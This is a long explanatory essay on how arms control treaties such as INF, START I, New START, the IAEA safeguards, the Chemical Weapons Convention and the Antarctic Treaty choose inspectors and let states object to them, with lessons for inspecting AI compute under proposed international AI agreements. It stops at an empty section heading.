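# Who chooses the inspectors? Selection and consent rules in arms control and in proposals for AI compute

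## What does a state agree to when it accepts an inspector?

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states may build, keep or test, and many include ways to check compliance. The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines verification as the process one country uses to assess whether another is complying with an agreement. Much of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening posts. These operate from outside the other country and need nobody's permission. An on-site inspection does need permission, because foreign inspectors have to enter a base, factory or laboratory, where they may examine records, interview staff and take samples.

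Inspectors on the ground can settle questions that satellite images leave open. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council pictures of what he described as decontamination trucks at an Iraqi chemical weapons facility. According to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, a research paper from about 2004, they were probably water trucks, and inspectors had already seen them up close.

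The inspected party is the state whose territory or facility the inspection team enters. The requesting party is a state that asks for an inspection of another state. The inspectorate is the body that supplies the team. Sometimes the inspectors are the other side's own officials, an arrangement called party-on-party inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, used this method. The parties carried out 851 inspections in 13 years, and Americans led roughly 60 percent of them. Other treaties rely on an international inspectorate, whose staff work for an organization and answer to it. The model for these is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had an interest in the question as the agency's director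 general at the time, argued in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that inspectors loyal to an impartial organization can create more confidence than national ones.

Inspections also differ in what triggers them. A routine inspection visits a declared site under a standing schedule or quota. A challenge inspection visits a suspicious site at short notice, usually at another state's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for both. Inspectors give 36 to 120 hours' notice of a routine visit, and by March 1999 they had made about 430 such visits in nearly thirty countries. For a challenge inspection, they can be at the border twelve hours after notice is given, unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop them. No state had requested a challenge inspection by March 1999, and none had by the time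 of the Arms Control Association's paper. Leslie-Anne Levy, who described the system in the UNIDIR journal, found this both a relief and a worry, since there were already rumors of incomplete declarations and no state was using the procedure meant to investigate them.

### Three consents

A state that "accepts inspections" may have agreed to any of three things, and diplomats and commentators often run them together.

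A state first consents to the treaty, which sets the limits on inspections. By ratifying it, the state accepts that certain kinds of inspection may happen at certain kinds of place, with the equipment and notice the text allows. ElBaradei stated a general rule that no verification system can be more stringent than the legal instrument it is based on.

Some treaties let a state accept inspections in general but refuse a request for a particular visit. Levy judged non-routine inspections under these treaties to be of very limited use for that reason. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to avoid this problem by having states give up the right to refuse when they join.

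A state also consents to individual inspectors. Before inspecting, a person must normally go through designation, the procedure that makes a named person eligible to inspect in a given state. The inspected party commonly has an objection right, which lets it refuse a proposed inspector or one already on the list, though the terms vary a good deal between treaties. A state can also keep an inspector out by denying a visa.

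An invented case shows how far apart these can lie. Suppose states A and B have banned a type of missile and have set up an inspectorate that may visit at short notice. B suspects that A is hiding some of the missiles in a depot. A has ratified the treaty, files its declarations on time and pays its dues. When the team asks to see the depot, A reports a fuel leak and asks for nine days, and in those nine days it moves the missiles. Or A opens the depot within the hour and objects to two members of the team, who happen to be the only ones able to read an X-ray image of a missile canister. The others arrive promptly, receive every courtesy, walk past the canisters and file a report that mentions no violation. (The skill is a real one. American inspectors at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk took X-ray images of canisters to make sure that the missiles leaving the factory were permitted ones and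 not banned SS-20s.)

In both versions, A has honored its consent to the treaty as far as anyone can show. But refusing a visit is much stronger evidence against a state than refusing a particular inspector. ElBaradei described reluctance to cooperate as a timely warning, and nuclear inspectors can presume that a state which blocks them has something to hide. An innocent state, however, might have good reasons to keep a particular person out.

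### What each side fears

The oldest of those reasons is fear of spying, which led the Soviet Union to resist on-site inspection for some forty years. Jacob Malik, its representative at the United Nations, complained in 1948 that other states would learn everything they wanted to know and then find a pretext for dropping disarmament. Nikita Khrushchev later told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he sounded like a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. The suspicion had some basis, since Washington sometimes proposed inspections partly to embarrass Moscow. It also rests on the difference, noted by the Congressional Research Service, between the fairly narrow information a state needs to judge compliance and the much wider information its intelligence services would like to have. An inspector who also reports to one of those services is looking for both kinds of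 information.

Companies fear leaks as much as governments do. Opponents of challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention warned of "fishing expeditions" for trade secrets, and biotechnology firms helped keep an intrusive inspection system out of the Biological Weapons Convention for the same reason. In Iraq, inspectors carried off written records, and even an honest team searching files for evidence of weapons may well come across defense plans or the private affairs of the leadership.

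The inspected party also fears a biased finding. Governments must decide what an inspection report means, and the inspector influences their judgment by choosing what to write down and in what tone.

Managed access partly addresses spying and leaks. It sets negotiated limits on what inspectors see at a site, to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Under the chemical treaty, a challenged facility may shroud equipment, put documents away and log off its computers. It must still show enough to answer the specific accusation, and inspectors keep the right to take relevant photographs and samples. Managed access can partly replace a right to object to inspectors, because a state that trusts these protections has less reason to be selective about who comes. But an experienced engineer may still learn a lot from the outline of a covered machine, and managed access does not prevent inspectors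 from writing a biased report.

The requesting party, by contrast, fears that inspectors will lack the skill to recognize a violation. New inspectors at the chemical weapons organization, many of them already experienced chemists or munitions specialists, trained for five more months before their first mission. Levy still thought the organization might be ill-prepared for a real challenge inspection because it had never had one. The requesting party also fears that inspectors will come to serve the interests of the state they inspect, or will simply defer to it. In the treaty's first two years, some members claimed the right to copy everything inspectors collected during a visit, including their notebooks. Others objected that inspectors who expect the host to read their notes will hesitate to write anything critical. Inspectors who know the host can strike them off the list have a similar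 reason to hold back.

These fears conflict over the same people, because the specialist most likely to spot a hidden violation is usually the one who could learn the most about matters the treaty doesn't cover. No list of names will satisfy both sides completely, so a selection rule has to give one side's fear priority. The possible rules range from giving the inspected party no say to dual approval, where the inspected and requesting parties must both approve each team member.

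### Strength and trust

Two measures help in comparing such rules. The first is the strength of verification, meaning the chance that it detects a violation in time. The "in time" condition comes from American practice in the 1970s, when US officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch violations that mattered only politically, but the Congressional Research Service found that the two standards differed little when officials defended treaties before the Senate. Detection is never certain under either standard, because one inspection covers one place at one time and can prove that a forbidden object exists but not that there are none.

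A regime is also only about as strong as its weakest part. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, that a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would catch nine in ten violations at declared sites and three in ten at hidden ones. A sensible cheat will use a hidden site, so the regime's chance of catching it is three in ten. The same reasoning applies to inspectors, because excellent cameras and generous access add little if the inspected party can remove everyone who can interpret the images.

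Trust here means each side's willingness to rely on the finding, even if the parties neither like nor believe each other. The Congressional Research Service calls verification almost always a matter of judgment, because political leaders must decide what ambiguous evidence means and can choose to ignore it. In Iraq, sound findings went unused. Shortly before UN inspectors returned there in 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney called such inspections "at best useless". After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group, with more money, more time and freer access, reached essentially the same result as the inspectors. The reverse failure would be a team so agreeable to both governments that they accept its reports but learn nothing from them.

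Both sides have to believe the finding because each is deciding what to do next. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint under a possible AI pact is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. A clean report that the requesting party doubts gives it no reason to hold back. The inspected party wants a report that will clear its name, and a team that its rival dismisses as tame cannot provide one. An adverse report is different because no one expects a guilty state to welcome it. Its effect depends on whether the accused state can plausibly tell other governments that its enemies picked the team, which would give those governments an excuse to do nothing.

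### Why AI compute can be inspected

AI compute means the specialized chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons why compute is easier to check than anything else in the field. Developers cannot train the most capable models without large amounts of it. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Large clusters also need a lot of power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

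Satellites alone will not be enough. The research group Epoch AI has traced only 15 percent of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific facilities. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and it could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the chips, so the 15 percent figure reflects the limits of public sources more than what a treaty inspectorate could find. But finding a data center is easier than determining what its chips are doing. Its location reveals little about their use, as Baker and colleagues note, and from orbit a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though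 labor-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

An inspector inside an AI data center is close to very valuable secrets. The most sensitive are a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Weights are stored as computer files, so they are easy to carry out. The data center also holds code, algorithms, training data and whatever customers have typed in. The UN board observes that even a site's location or total capacity can reveal something of strategic value. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises states to build AI data centers well away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors visiting the data centers do not see the installations.

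Some researchers hope that devices in or beside the chips can do most of the monitoring. The UN board finds this attractive where it is hard to find a third-party auditor everyone trusts. It also reports that expert opinion on such hardware ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Until the hardware exists, people will have to inspect in person, and the governments concerned have barely begun to discuss who those people should be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development and made verification central to it because the United States and China do not trust each other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think that verification could let the two countries agree on more, but say that some of the available mechanisms are less mature than others. In late 2026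 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

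## How do the main treaties choose inspectors, and who may object?

Arms control treaties settle who may serve as an inspector well before an inspection team travels. The inspected party receives a list of names to review, and only people cleared in this review can join a team later. The treaties differ over who writes the list, how long the inspected party has to answer, which reasons count for refusing someone, and what happens if it doesn't answer. These rules determine whether a government can object only to a suspected spy or also to the one person likely to find something.

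When treaty parties inspect each other, each government lists its own citizens as inspectors. An international inspectorate proposes members of its staff, who come from many countries. In Antarctica, states merely announce whom they are sending.

### Rival governments: the INF Treaty and START I

When the INF Treaty entered into force in June 1988, each government had one day to hand over three lists of up to 200 people each. One list named aircrew. Another named the inspectors who would make short visits to missile bases and similar sites, mostly in teams of up to ten. The third named the people who would live beside a missile factory, up to 30 at a time, and watch what left it, as Americans did at Votkinsk. START I later called people in this role monitors.

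For resident inspectors, the reviewing government had 20 days to report that it found someone unacceptable. It did not have to give a reason, and the name came off the list. For short-visit inspectors, the government had the same 20 days to inform the other side "of its agreement" to each person proposed. The protocol gives no grounds for withholding that agreement and, read literally, does not allow the government to disagree. The different rule for residents suggests that the drafters intended this. If so, a government that wanted to exclude a short-visit inspector had to rely on a separate rule about misconduct.

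That rule let either government remove an inspector at any time if it determined that he had broken the inspection conditions, had ever committed a crime on its territory, or had a criminal sentence or an expulsion on his record. The other side then had to strike his name immediately and, if he was in the country, withdraw him. No court or joint commission had to confirm the finding first.

The United States and the Soviet Union were the only parties to the INF Treaty, but many of their missiles were based in other countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that on-site inspections there also needed those countries' consent. The basing countries also had some influence over who could inspect, because a crime in one of them, or expulsion from one, was grounds for removing an inspector from the list entirely. So a Soviet inspector whom Belgium had once expelled could also lose access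 to missile sites in the United States, if the Americans raised the expulsion.

START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' long-range nuclear forces, expanded these rules and made them more exact. Under the inspection rules in the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each side could list up to 400 inspectors and 300 monitors, all its own citizens. It supplied each person's full name, date and place of birth and, if available, passport number. The other side had 20 days to accept or object to each name.

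The host government could object to a proposed inspector only if he was under indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction, or had been expelled by that government. It could reject a proposed monitor simply because it found him unacceptable. Once either was on the list, the host could remove him only on one of the three grounds that applied to inspectors or for breaking the inspection rules, and it had to state its reason. The notice required for a first-round objection recorded only that the government objected, although an objection to an inspector still had to rest on one of the three grounds.

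START I gave the host somewhat less discretion than the INF Treaty did. Under the INF Treaty, a government could remove a person on its own determination that he had committed a crime. START I required an indictment or a conviction, which takes at least some formal action by a prosecutor or a court.

Neither text explains why monitors got weaker protection, but it is probably because the host has more to fear from a monitor than from a short-visit inspector, and the inspecting party can replace him with less disruption. A short-visit inspector spends a day or two on a base with an escort. A monitor lives near a weapons plant for months, and under the INF Treaty he could, with permission, take leisure trips up to 50 kilometers away. If he is removed, the plant, which runs all year, will still be there when his replacement arrives. A surprise visit to a base depends much more on having a qualified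 team ready at the right hour.

For most short-notice inspections, START I also prevented the host from tailoring its objections to the site. The inspecting party sent the names of its team at least 16 hours before landing, but named the site only after the team was in the country, normally at least four hours after arrival. For some other inspections, it gave 72 hours' notice and disclosed the team and the site together. The host could then object with the site in mind, but still only on the closed list of grounds.

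The host also had to issue visas, valid for at least 24 months, to everyone it had accepted. Without this rule, a government could approve an inspector and then withhold the visa when the inspector was needed. The inspecting party could amend its list once every 21 days and add up to 30 inspectors each time, or about 500 a year, so the host could not easily have left it short of inspectors.

This protection is incomplete because the host can create some of the permitted grounds itself. A state that expels an embassy official during a diplomatic quarrel also gains, perhaps unintentionally, a permanent ground for refusing him as an inspector. Its prosecutors can bring an indictment, and its officials can decide that an inspector has broken the rules, in which case the inspecting party must recall him promptly. Such moves are public and others could copy them, which discourages them somewhat,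 but a determined government could still make them.

The closed list also had a disadvantage for the inspected party. Under START I, the United States had to admit a man on the Russian list even if American counterintelligence officers were certain he worked for military intelligence, provided it had never charged or expelled him. The two governments accepted this for short visits, and the rules on inspectors' conduct helped make it tolerable. Escorts could accompany a team throughout its stay, and they examined its equipment at the airport to make sure it had no functions unrelated to the treaty.

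### New START, and how its inspections ended

New START replaced the older treaty in February 2011. Both negotiating teams included former START inspectors, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the designation procedure changed little. *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis, puts the limit at 300 inspectors per side, again all citizens of the inspecting party. The parties exchanged their first lists within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force and had another 30 days to issue visas, so that inspections could begin on day 60. The treaty had no resident monitors, so it required no list of them.

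The grounds for objecting to an inspector were still indictment, conviction and expulsion, but the host could now also refuse someone it had earlier removed for breaking the inspection rules. Under the START I wording, a government could apparently propose such a person again, and the other side would have had no ground to object at the list stage. The host could still object to aircrew simply because it found them "unacceptable".

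Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, with teams of no more than ten, so a list of 300 inspectors was enough for thirty full teams. In the first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17. The treaty limited what each inspector could learn or reveal. Inspectors spoke to the host's personnel only through the escort. They could not operate cameras, so the host took photographs at their request. They could not publish what they had seen unless both governments agreed, even after they stopped serving as inspectors. Like managed access, these controls reduced the host's need to choose who visited.

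The inspections ended for reasons unrelated to particular inspectors. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022, after long talks about restarting them, Russia announced that it was exempting all its inspectable facilities. It complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions, imposed after its invasion of Ukraine, kept Russian inspectors from reaching the United States while Americans could still reach Russia. The United States denied that these measures prevented Russian inspections.

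New START let a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection under exceptional circumstances. *New START ABA* gives the examples of an air base supporting military operations and a facility badly damaged in a natural disaster. These examples are not exhaustive, but the parties had agreed that exemptions would be infrequent. The negotiators also had in mind emergencies unrelated to the US-Russian strategic relationship. Exempting every facility at once over a dispute with the other party is hard to reconcile with that.

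In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. In June 2023 the United States responded with a countermeasure, revoking the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew and denying their pending applications. This shut out everyone on the Russian list, though the United States had not objected to any of them under the treaty's designation rules. Those rules protect a person's place on the list by limiting the grounds for objection, but they gave no protection against a state that refused all visits.

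New START expired on February 5, 2026, and neither the United States nor Russia now has a right to inspect the other's strategic nuclear forces. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, but such a deal wouldn't give inspectors a right to enter missile bases. Russia says it offered to keep to the old warhead limits for another year and got no answer from Washington.

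Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on September 28 that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday", because the subject needs long and meticulous work by experts, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). On October 20 he called the absence of any treaty framework "extremely dangerous", according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*. A day earlier, President Trump had said he was open to discussing nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping around the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in China.

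The governments also disagree about who should take part. Washington wants China in any new agreement, while Peskov insists that Moscow cannot ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Adding parties would reopen the question of whose citizens inspect whom. START I faced a milder version of this problem when the Soviet Union broke up and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all became parties. Its rules came to allow for embassy officials from several states at the airport, in case an inspection team included citizens of more than one. But those four states had inherited one side of an existing treaty, while Russia, China and the United States would be three rivals. Each country's list of inspectors would have to be acceptable to the other two.

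### The IAEA: from consent to silence

At least on paper, an inspected state has more say over the choice of IAEA inspectors than over inspectors who are officers of a rival.

The agency's founding statute of 1956 requires it only to consult the state concerned before designating inspectors. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign safeguards agreements based on INFCIRC/153, a text from the early 1970s that requires the agency to secure the state's consent. The director general writes to the state with each candidate's name, nationality, qualifications and grade. The state has 30 days to reply, and the director general may designate the people it has accepted.

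The text attaches no consequence to missing the deadline. If the state doesn't answer, it has not accepted the candidate, so the director general cannot designate them. A government that wants to keep someone out can therefore avoid the embarrassment of refusing by not replying. At the start of an agreement, however, inspectors need to check the state's first inventory of nuclear material, and the agency may appoint inspectors temporarily for that work if designation can't be completed within about 30 days of the agreement's entry into force.

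The state may also object to an inspector at any time after accepting them, and it needs no grounds. The agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general refers the matter to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board considers it "with a view to appropriate action", which does not commit it to any particular step.

The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, reverses the effect of a state's silence. The director general notifies the state when the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the designation stands unless the state rejects that official within three months. The notice counts as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail, so a government can't delay the deadline by claiming that the letter never came.

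The state now has three months to object to an inspector, three times as long as before, but the change still favors the agency. To exclude someone, the state must now refuse in writing and under its own name, so the director general and the Board can count its refusals. It must also provide a visa within a month of a request, and the visa must be valid for at least a year.

Under the Additional Protocol, a state can still object to an inspector later, and the director general must then withdraw the designation. Neither text imposes a waiting period before the objection takes effect or protects members of a team that is about to travel from removal. An inspected state can therefore remove a person who has become too well informed, as Iran did with several experienced inspectors in 2023. The older rule, under which silence blocks a designation, still applies to states that have not brought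 the protocol into force.

### Routine designation under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps the right to object to an inspector without giving reasons, and its rules on objections mainly control when a state can use that right. The procedure is in the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

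The Secretariat had 30 days from the convention's entry into force to send every member state a list of proposed inspectors and inspection assistants. The list gave their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. Each state had to acknowledge the list immediately. A person on the list counts as designated to a state unless that state declares in writing, within 30 days of its acknowledgment, that it does not accept him or her. The state doesn't have to give a reason. The same steps apply when the Secretariat adds or replaces inspectors.

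An inspector whom a state refuses can't work on that state's territory or in any other place under its control, but remains available for everywhere else. If necessary, the Secretariat proposes more people. For a facility that one member state runs on another's territory, such as an overseas military depot, inspectors have to pass the designation procedure with both states, so either government can object to them.

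The 30-day period starts when the state acknowledges the list, which is a weak point. The state must acknowledge it immediately, but the annex has no equivalent of the IAEA's seven-day rule for a government that fails to do so. A state that withheld its acknowledgment would be breaking a plain obligation, and it would gain less than it could by objecting.

A state may also object at any time to someone already designated. The objection takes effect 30 days after the Secretariat receives it. A state that has received notice of an inspection may not try to remove anyone named on the inspection team.

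The two rules work together. Suppose the Secretariat receives an objection to an inspector, an expert in nerve agents, on March 1. She remains eligible until March 31. On March 10 the Secretariat notifies the state of an inspection to begin two days later, and her name is on the team list, which the notice must include. The state has to admit her. It could not have kept her out by acting faster either, because the 30-day delay is much longer than the notice of a routine visit, which is at most five days. Had the state first thought of objecting on March 10, after reading the list, the bar on removals would have stopped it outright. (If the inspection ran past March 31, the position would be less clear, though the annex makes the right to object subject to the bar.)

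A government can get around the delay and the bar on removals only by planning ahead and striking off the nerve agent expert long before it has anything to hide. For that case, the drafters required each state to accept enough inspectors for people to be available and to rotate. If the director-general thinks that refusals are preventing this, or if they otherwise hamper the Secretariat's work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The second condition covers the loss of a skill, since a state could refuse only the two or three best specialists and still accept plenty of inspectors.

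He also decides when the condition is met, and he doesn't need to show that the state acted in bad faith. Unlike the IAEA's director general under INFCIRC/153, he doesn't have to wait for repeated refusals. But the annex does not specify what the Council should do after a referral, and gives it no express power to put a refused inspector back on the list. A referral would probably put political pressure on the state, since it has to explain to other governments why it keeps refusing inspectors they admit.

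Here too, the state must issue visas by a fixed deadline, within 30 days of acknowledging the list. The visas must allow multiple entries and be valid for at least two years. When a team arrives, the state must ensure its immediate entry. If the state believes that inspectors have abused their immunities, it consults the director-general about whether an abuse occurred. Under START I, by contrast, the host could have an inspector recalled if it determined on its own that he had broken the rules.

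Because the annex requires no reasons, each government can decide for itself when to object. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 guides the President's decision. He must give great weight to his reasonable belief that the inspector is or has been a member of, or participant in, a group involved in terrorism, has committed an act that would be a felony under American law, or would pose a risk to the country's national security or economic well-being by serving on the team.

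"Economic well-being" is a broad ground, and reflects the chemical industry's worry about trade secrets. A President could plausibly apply it to any inspector who had worked for a foreign competitor. He needs only a reasonable belief, not an indictment or conviction, and no court may review his objections under the act. He may also object on grounds other than the act's three considerations. The statute mostly pushes a reluctant President toward refusing inspectors. A separate provision lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty whose drafters meant states to give up the right to refuse visits when they joined.

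These rules cover only the inspectors. A state that challenges another may also want to send its own representative, and both this convention and the nuclear test ban treaty have separate rules for that.

### Antarctica: notice without consent

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Each state entitled to take part in the treaty's decision-making meetings may appoint inspectors, whom the treaty calls observers, from among its own nationals. It tells the other states with the same right who the inspectors are and when an appointment ends, but the treaty gives those states no procedure for objecting.

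These inspectors may enter any part of Antarctica at any time and inspect all stations, installations and equipment there. They may also inspect ships and aircraft wherever these load or unload cargo or people. While they are in Antarctica for this work, they answer only to their own country's courts, so a host can't stop them by arresting or indicting them. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted these terms during the Cold War, almost thirty years before they let each other's inspectors into missile bases.

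The Antarctic Treaty's parties could give up the right to object to inspectors because they had little to protect. The treaty sets aside disputes over who owns Antarctic territory, so an inspector's visit implies little about sovereignty. The stations are for science, and the treaty calls for states to exchange their scientific results. A spy at a weather station might learn something useful, but nothing comparable to the design of a warhead. The Antarctic rule shows that rival powers can do without a right to object when a site holds few secrets, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so for a missile plant or a data center that stores valuable model weights.

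### Which clauses prevent abuse?

A state can abuse its right to object to inspectors in two main ways. It can object at the last minute, when it learns who is coming and has something to hide, or it can reject people on the list over several years so that the best inspectors are never available. A clause that prevents one kind of abuse may not prevent the other.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the clearest protection against last-minute objections, because its delay on objections and its bar on removals apply whatever the state's reasons. START I limited the grounds for objection and kept the site secret until the team had landed. That probably worked well enough between two governments that could each reject the other's inspectors, but the host could still accuse a team member of misconduct and have him recalled during the visit. The IAEA texts provide the weakest protection against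 late objections.

It is harder to prevent a government from wearing down an inspectorate by refusing inspectors a few at a time. The best defense is a closed list of grounds for refusal, so that a government can't reject someone merely for being good at the job. Only the treaties whose parties inspect each other have such a list. Under those treaties, each government could also retaliate, though no clause provided for this. If Moscow struck off thirty American inspectors on weak grounds, Washington could do the same to thirty Russians. Iran has no inspectors of its own to lose when it refuses an IAEA official. An international organization therefore has to apply the pressure itself, which is why both the IAEA and the chemical weapons treaty provide for referring refusals to a council of states.

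Long lists also help, but only where inspectors are interchangeable. Losing five inspectors from a list of 300 hardly matters when teams have ten members, unless those five are the only ones with a particular skill. Of these treaties, only the chemical weapons treaty has a referral clause that plainly covers that case, because it lets the director-general act when refusals hamper the work in some other way. An inspectorate for AI compute would need a similar clause if it depended on a few specialists in, say, chip security.

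The rule that silence counts as acceptance places almost no burden on the inspected party, because a state with a real concern about an inspector can still object in writing. It also prevents the easiest form of obstruction, which is simply not replying. Visa deadlines similarly limit stalling at the next stage. A state can still refuse under either rule, but it has to do so openly, and other governments can then ask why.

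The table sets out the rules for inspectors under each treaty, with resident monitors shown separately where the rules differ.

| Treaty | Who proposes | Who may object | By when | On what grounds | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, short visits | Inspecting party, from its own citizens | Inspected party | Reply due in 20 days; removal for misconduct at any time | No grounds given at the list stage; later, breach of the rules, a crime or an expulsion | Name comes off the list; inspector leaves the country at once |
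| INF, resident monitors | Inspecting party, from its own citizens | Inspected party | 20 days; removal for misconduct at any time | "Unacceptable" is enough at first; later, as for short visits | Name comes off the list |
| START I, inspectors | Inspecting party, from its own citizens (up to 400) | Inspected party | 20 days; later if a permitted ground comes to light | Indictment, conviction or expulsion; later, also breach of the rules | Name comes off the list; inspecting party can amend its list every 21 days |
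| START I, monitors | Inspecting party, from its own citizens (up to 300) | Inspected party | 20 days; later if a permitted ground comes to light | "Unacceptable" is enough at first; later, as for inspectors | As for inspectors |
| New START (expired February 2026) | Inspecting party, from its own citizens (up to 300) | Inspected party | During review of the lists, with first visas due 30 days after the exchange | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or earlier removal for breaking the rules | Person cannot inspect; inspecting party can amend its list |
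| IAEA, INFCIRC/153 | Director general | Inspected state | Reply due in 30 days, but silence is not acceptance; objection at any time | None needed | Agency proposes someone else; repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board of Governors |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | Director general, after Board approval | Inspected state | Three months, then silence is acceptance; withdrawal on request at any time | None needed | Person cannot inspect there; the safeguards agreement's referral rule still applies |
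| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine designation | Technical Secretariat | Inspected state, and the host state if different | 30 days from acknowledgment, then silence is acceptance; later objections take 30 days to work; no removals after notice of an inspection | None needed | Secretariat proposes others as necessary; director-general refers harmful refusals to the Executive Council |
| Antarctic Treaty | Each state with decision-making rights, from its own nationals | Nobody | No deadline | None | No refusal procedure |

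## What say does the state requesting an inspection have?

Under the INF Treaty and its successors, a state that wanted an inspection sent its own inspectors. A state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention chooses which state to accuse, which site to name and when to act, but it cannot send its own inspectors. The director-general of the chemical weapons organization picks the team, and the inspected state negotiates with the team over what the team may see. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a 1996 ban on nuclear explosions that has not entered into force, divides these powers similarly, but the requesting state must also win a vote before the inspection can go ahead.

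### From the request to the gate

The timetable is in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case in which the United States accuses a country called Erehwon of making chemical weapons at a state-owned industrial complex. The case shows how the deadlines fit together, but not how often real states would obstruct inspectors, because the organizers wrote it to expose problems.

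At 7:45 on a Monday morning, American diplomats hand the request to the director-general in The Hague and fax it to the 41 members of the Executive Council. The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry (here Erehwon's only international airport), the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also describe the suspected violation and give the information behind the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of proof, and the requesting state can keep its sources secret. It can also withhold the exact location for a while, as the Americans do here, in case a Council member warns Erehwon.

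The Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection but doesn't. At four on Tuesday morning, the director-general tells Erehwon which site the inspectors will visit. The first four inspectors arrive at five that afternoon, an hour after the minimum twelve hours' notice ends.

The inspected party's deadlines run from the team's landing. Within 12 hours, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Within 24 hours, it must accept the perimeter that the requesting party has drawn around the site or propose another, and within 36 hours it must bring the team to the perimeter. If the two parties still disagree, they can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours, after which the inspected party's proposed perimeter becomes final. The inspected party must let the team inside within 108 hours of the landing, the sum of the 36 and 72 hours.

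The inspected state's perimeter must enclose the whole requested perimeter, so it can't leave out the suspicious building. A larger perimeter can still help a state that is cheating, because it keeps inspectors at the fence farther from that building and gives the state more places to hide things. Inspectors may check trucks leaving the site, but not private cars.

Erehwon and the team agree on the perimeter 28 hours after the landing, but Erehwon keeps the team outside until hour 108. The annex requires access "as soon as possible" and no later than hour 108. According to Tucker, the US Defense Department considered the full 108 hours an absolute right, though others disputed this. On the American reading, the delay gives an innocent state time to find site maps and cover up unrelated secrets, but it also gives a guilty state five days to clean up, counting the notice before the landing.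 Access is much faster at declared chemical weapons sites and declared industrial plants, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and can enter after a briefing of at most three hours.

Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless the inspected party agrees to more. The team and the inspected party negotiate access room by room, without the requesting party. The inspected party must allow as much access as it can but may protect national security. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in another way. Erehwon lets the team into five of a laboratory's fifteen rooms, chosen at random. It refuses to let the team sample some drums of what looks like chemical waste, and the inspectors leave with their doubts unresolved.

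The inspected party also has more influence over the report. It sees a draft of the final version and can propose changes, which the Secretariat may accept or reject. The annex does not give the requesting party this opportunity.

### Who goes, and who is barred

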